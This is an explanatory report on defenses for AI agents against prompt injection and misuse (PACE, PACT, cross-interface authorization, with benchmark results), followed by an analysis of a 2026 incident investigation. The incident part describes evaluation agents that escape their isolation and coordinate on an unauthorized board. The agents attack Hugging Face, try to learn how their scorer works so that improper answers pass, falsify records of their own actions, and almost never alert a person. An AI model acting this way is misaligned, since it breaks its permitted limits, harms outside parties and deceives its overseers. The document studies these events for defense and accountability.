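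The permissions can be narrow and temporary. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that turns the user's request into a capability limited by purpose, resource, arguments, budget and expiry time. The system also limits how far the agent can delegate that capability. It creates capabilities only from the authenticated request, so nothing the model writes or reads can create a new one or widen an old one.

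Inspecting a tool before installing it cannot replace this runtime check. Li, Wang and colleagues consider two email tools that have identical code and differ only in their written instructions for what the model should put in the message. One set of instructions is harmless, and the other leads the model to disclose a secret. A reviewer who has the same evidence about both tools and must never approve the leaking one has to keep the runtime check on both.

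### Tracking where an argument came from

Even an agent with narrow permissions has to fill in some details from outside text. If a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page should determine the body of the email but not its recipient. A check that considers only whether outside text influenced the call as a whole can't distinguish this harmless email from one whose recipient was also chosen by the page, so it must block both or allow both.

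Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, address this with a system called PACT, which checks each argument separately. It gives every argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. It also labels every value with its sources, ranked from trusted constants through the user and tool results down to external content. When the agent combines two values *a* and *b*, the result keeps both sets of sources and the lower level of trust:

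trust(*a* combined with *b*) = min(trust(*a*), trust(*b*)).

An instruction on a web page therefore cannot gain trust by passing through several tools. In a controlled test, PACT stopped 100% of attacks with this tracking between steps and 80% without it.

PACT stopped every attack and allowed every harmless action in 17 test scenarios when the researchers supplied correct labels. In practice, software has to infer the labels. On 20 real tools, the inferred labels were correct 87.1% of the time for an argument's role and 77.4% of the time for a value's source. PACT uses the more cautious label when the inference is uncertain, so many of its errors block harmless work.

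The researchers also ran PACT on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks and 27 attack tasks. On three of the five models, PACT stopped all the attacks, and so did CaMeL, an earlier defense that keeps the agent's planning separate from its handling of outside text.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | With CaMeL | With PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
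| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

These agents completed 4 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks with PACT, a much smaller drop than with CaMeL. PACT stopped only one to three more of the 27 attack tasks, because the undefended models already resisted 89% to 96% of them. For the other two models, PACT's security is 96.3% in the paper's text but 100% in its table. All five models are well behind current ones.

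### What PACE's tests measured

PACE combines two checks. The first traces how untrusted or secret material could reach a harmful effect and looks for a step to block. The second compares the effects of a request with the capability created from the user's instructions. Li, Wang and colleagues tested each check alone and both together on the same cases, using a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The table gives the results on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn.

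| Defense | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full tested version | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check alone comes close to Schneider's monitor that refuses everything. On AgentDyn it stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of its tasks. The authority check provided most of the protection with a much smaller loss of completed tasks, though it still reduced their number by nearly half on AgentDyn.

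On the full benchmarks, by contrast, PACE reduced completed work by at most 2.92 percentage points. The researchers note that the smaller set had a different mix of tasks. A shop could not tell from these figures whether PACE would reduce its agent's completed work by 3% or by half, so it would have to measure the effect on its own requests.

PACE did not stop every attack on the full benchmarks either. In the worst group of AgentDojo attacks, the success rate fell from 100% to 8.1% for a GPT model and from 99.8% to 5.1% for a DeepSeek model. In a separate test, a program searched for attacks that would make the agent exceed its authority. It succeeded against the undefended agent on 21 of 30 goals and against PACE on none. With so few goals, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%.

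PACE also has a theorem, but it covers a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can restore a request that the path check blocked if the authority check accepts it, and it lets some low-impact requests through even if they fail part of the authority check. A buyer therefore could not assume that the tested version has the proven guarantee. Even the stricter version is not guaranteed to prevent all leaks of secrets, since a refusal can itself reveal something to whoever sees it.

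### One rule for several interfaces

An agent that operates a computer can often produce the same effect in several ways. It might share a document by clicking a button, typing a command or calling a service directly. Complete mediation requires the same rule to apply to all of them.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that converts each request into a standard description of its effect, including who is acting, on what, for whom and how much. The system applies its rule to that description, regardless of the interface. Each permission has a start and end time, and the system checks it again just before the effect occurs. An approval for one interface does not carry over to another, because the two may fill in missing details differently.

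The system also keeps a history of the agent's actions across interfaces. If the agent reads a confidential document through one interface and then uses its contents in a message to an outsider through another, the system treats the two steps together as a disclosure, even if each was permissible alone. This is similar to Schneider's rule against sending after reading, but more selective, because it tracks the document's contents instead of blocking every later message.

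Zhu and Wang's reference version covers 12 kinds of effect, five interfaces and 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two implementations, and an independent program confirmed that all 3,464 results followed the rules. It also rejected all 26 faulty variants they created to test it. These were simulations of the protocol, so they show that the design is consistent but not how much work a real agent could do under it. Zhu and Wang state that availability is not one of their security goals.

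The proofs assume that the list of routes matches the deployed system exactly. Software can confirm that each listed route passes through the check, but the method cannot find a route that nobody listed. Each new tool or software update can add a route, so the guarantee lasts only if an operator keeps the list current.

### Harm within permission

Some security writers regard such boundaries as the main answer to unpredictable agents. SecureWorld argues for enforcing policy on actions "regardless of intent", as companies already do with employees. *Managing Malevolent AI Agents*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends securing an agent so that it cannot cause material harm even if it misbehaves. It adds that validating the agent once is not enough, and that other systems should keep checking it while it works.

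An agent can still do harm with only the permissions it needs. A shop's agent allowed to answer customers can tell one of them that a cracked lamp is safe to use. A coding agent allowed to propose changes can submit a discount calculation that is wrong only for unusual orders. In both cases, every recipient, file and amount is within the rules. Fan and colleagues state that PACT's guarantee does not cover harmful text in a permitted field, or cases where an agent picks a dangerous tool but fills in only trusted values. In the LeanGuard tests, the attacks that still succeeded did harm through what the agent wrote.

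Schneider's theorem does not rule out a monitor for bad advice, because a dangerous reply is a definite bad event that a monitor could block if it could recognize one. But recognizing the dangerous reply requires knowledge of lamps and electricity, and recognizing the faulty discount requires working out what the code should do. A gateway that could do this would need much of the agent's expertise. If it relied on another language model for that expertise, step 4 would depend on that model's judgment, and the guarantee would become an estimate.

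Supporters of boundaries can reasonably reply that we should change what the permission allows. The coding agent could submit changes only to a test system, where they would wait for automated tests and a human reviewer. The shop's agent could answer safety questions only with passages from the manufacturer's manual. Employers also accept some risk of bad advice from staff, and manage it by limiting how much any one person can do.

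These measures reduce the harm, but each has a drawback. A reviewer can miss a subtle error, and a passage from the manual may be accurate but answer the wrong question. The comparison with staff is also weaker than it looks, because a flawed agent may give every customer the same bad advice, while an employee serves only some of them. Limiting how many customers the agent serves before someone checks a sample of its replies would help, but it would slow service.

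AI companies tightened their restrictions after agents broke out of evaluations in the summer of 2026. But *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that nobody can contain or control what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

Taken literally, Verma's point goes too far, because a gateway can enforce a spending limit without access to the agent's reasoning. The point is stronger when applied to the premises, because only an outside record, such as the payment company's ledger, can reveal money leaving by a route that nobody listed. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly warned in 1975 that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the whole system.

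Observation also matters when an agent does harm through permitted actions, because the gateway has no reason to refuse them. Reading the agent's reasoning may reveal that it knew its advice was wrong, but an agent that is honestly mistaken will show no sign of this. The shop would have to check whether the advice is correct, or decide that its agent should not answer questions about electrical safety.

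## What could investigators establish about the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

The evaluations that agents broke out of in the summer of 2026 included OpenAI's test of how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. They got around both restrictions, exchanged messages on an unauthorized shared board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

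Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research then studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers the agents' reasoning and requests. It does not cover the extent of the break-in, so the evidence about effects comes from the two companies.

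### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face established some of the main effects before anyone knew whose agents had caused them. Its July 16 announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials.

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days. These were attempts, and most failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, said every destructive command the agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud services included a setting to simulate the command rather than execute it. A log that left out this setting would have made the commands look much more damaging than they were.

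The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached the live service.

Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from logs it found on an outside machine that the agents had taken over. Those logs would be weak evidence alone, because the agents fully controlled the machine. Hugging Face also matched the actions to its own platform's logs, which made the timeline much more credible. But the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems, so the platform logs are fully independent only if the agents could not reach them.

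The best evidence that the intruders were OpenAI's agents comes from comparing the two companies' records. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The companies gathered this evidence separately, so a coincidence is very unlikely.

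Hugging Face also said it found no evidence of tampering with public models and had verified that its published software packages were clean. The statement about the packages is stronger, because the weight of "no evidence" depends on how much the company could check.

### How many agents took part

Wijk and colleagues worked from two sets of records. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They reassembled the entries they could identify into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning traces and were often millions of tokens long.

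The investigators estimated from these records that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the actions the investigators could read made up a little over 90% of it. This is a good test of coverage because the board is a separate record from the transcripts.

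The test could not reveal agents that never used the board. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address, but the evaluation had launched tens of thousands of agents, and some of them shared files through other services. The figure of 1,200 therefore counts only agents that used this board, and more may have communicated in some way. The figure of 700 depends on what counts as joining the attack, and the investigators used AI for most of the reading.

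The name on a board message was poor evidence of who wrote it, because any agent could post under any name. One agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but the investigators found only 429 signed messages. They instead traced messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

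Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, a reasonable inference from the agents' actions and the datasets they opened. Wijk and colleagues, who had the reasoning traces, concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

Their explanation starts with tasks that agents could not complete in the permitted way. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without completing the tasks. But after reading the research paper behind the test, they expected an automated scorer to examine their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, though OpenAI was not running such a check. Since they could already produce the answers, they had little need to steal them, but they wanted to know how to get them accepted.

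To examine motives more closely, the investigators had AI analyze the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It could assign several motives to each agent:

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
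| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts hardly distinguish the two leading explanations, since most agents mentioned both. The AI also picked a primary motive for each agent. For about 60% it was learning about the scorer, and for about 30% it was finding solutions or records of other runs. These categories also overlap, because an agent might want the record of another run to find out how that run was scored.

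The investigators wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, but warned that they had not had time to check the classifications in detail. They found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and simply hoped to find something useful.

The agents' behavior supports the investigators' conclusion. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said that the agents kept working together after they had the answers and turned to the scoring system. Some risked failing their own tasks to send information about the scorer back to the board. Their willingness to take that risk is better evidence of what they were pursuing than their words alone.

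Nobody tested whether the agents' belief about the scorer caused the attack. Researchers could run the agents again, tell half of them that only the final answer counts, and compare how many in each group attack an outside company. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

The traces are more convincing evidence that agents recognized they were exceeding their instructions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found many such remarks, but only one agent that refused to take part for ethical reasons. They searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

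The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker, because it depends on the traces containing few signs of deception. Traces can leave out real influences on an agent's behavior, and the AI searching them may have missed examples. The investigators did find an agent that gave a malicious code change a harmless description, and they said they could not rule out worse cases.

### What falsified transcripts change

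In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The examples investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsifications would have been harder to detect, so the true share may be higher.

The agents altered the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, so the alterations have little direct effect on the finding about motive. The alterations also make little difference to the estimates of 1,200 and 700 agents, which don't depend on any single action. They matter much more for establishing whether a particular agent sent a particular command, since the transcript alone may be wrong. The findings about Hugging Face's data are the least affected, because the company kept its own logs.

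### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then let them return twice, for a total of six days on site. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. They received the larger set on the third visit. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that they also learned only then that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name and not a stage of a project.

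OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between June 26 and July 13. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. These limits excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and attacks on OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. The investigators could not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

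OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the reasoning traces, although the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased others, so readers cannot check the original wording. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

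The amount of material was also a problem, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the agents' point of view, which could have made their behavior look better than it was. Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. Hugging Face had avoided this conflict of interest by using another developer's open-weight model for its own analysis.

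The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR had said investigators should have in such cases. The table compares this with the access the investigators got.

| What METR asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
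| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since training was out of scope |

### Was the investigation independent enough?

Some readers thought these terms were too restrictive. Commenting on LessWrong, an online forum, one argued that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". OpenAI could remove material, and METR and Redwood depended on its goodwill for access to future incidents. The reader wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. Others objected to the narrow scope, the small team and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

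Wijk and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledged that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they wrote, "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions". They took no payment from OpenAI, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also praised OpenAI for sharing so much data. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this much detail.

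The reply is a reasonable defense of what the report says. Many of the report's findings are embarrassing for OpenAI, including that hundreds of agents joined the attack and that none tried to warn anyone, so pressure from the company probably did not produce them. But the reply does not address the objection to the scope, because investigators can answer seven questions honestly without having had any say in choosing them. Readers should also be more careful with findings that favor OpenAI, such as that agents rarely tried to deceive people, especially since those findings rest largely on an OpenAI model's analysis of the transcripts.

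### Independent records and the agents' own words

The message board's server stored every entry, but OpenAI ran the server and made the copy, so the table treats independence from the agents and independence from OpenAI separately.

| Finding | Main evidence | Independent of the agents? | Independent of OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders accessed five customer datasets | Hugging Face's logs | Yes, if the agents could not alter them | Yes |
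| The intruders were OpenAI's agents | Matching records from both companies | Largely | Partly, because Hugging Face held half the evidence |
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Stored messages and transcripts | Partly, because agents wrote the messages but not the whole transcript | No |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts and messages | Partly, because agents falsified some recorded actions | No |
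| Agents knew the attack was outside their task | Reasoning traces | No, these are the agents' own words | No |
| Agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Reasoning traces and messages, with some support from behavior | Mostly no | No |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Little sign of it in the traces | No | No |
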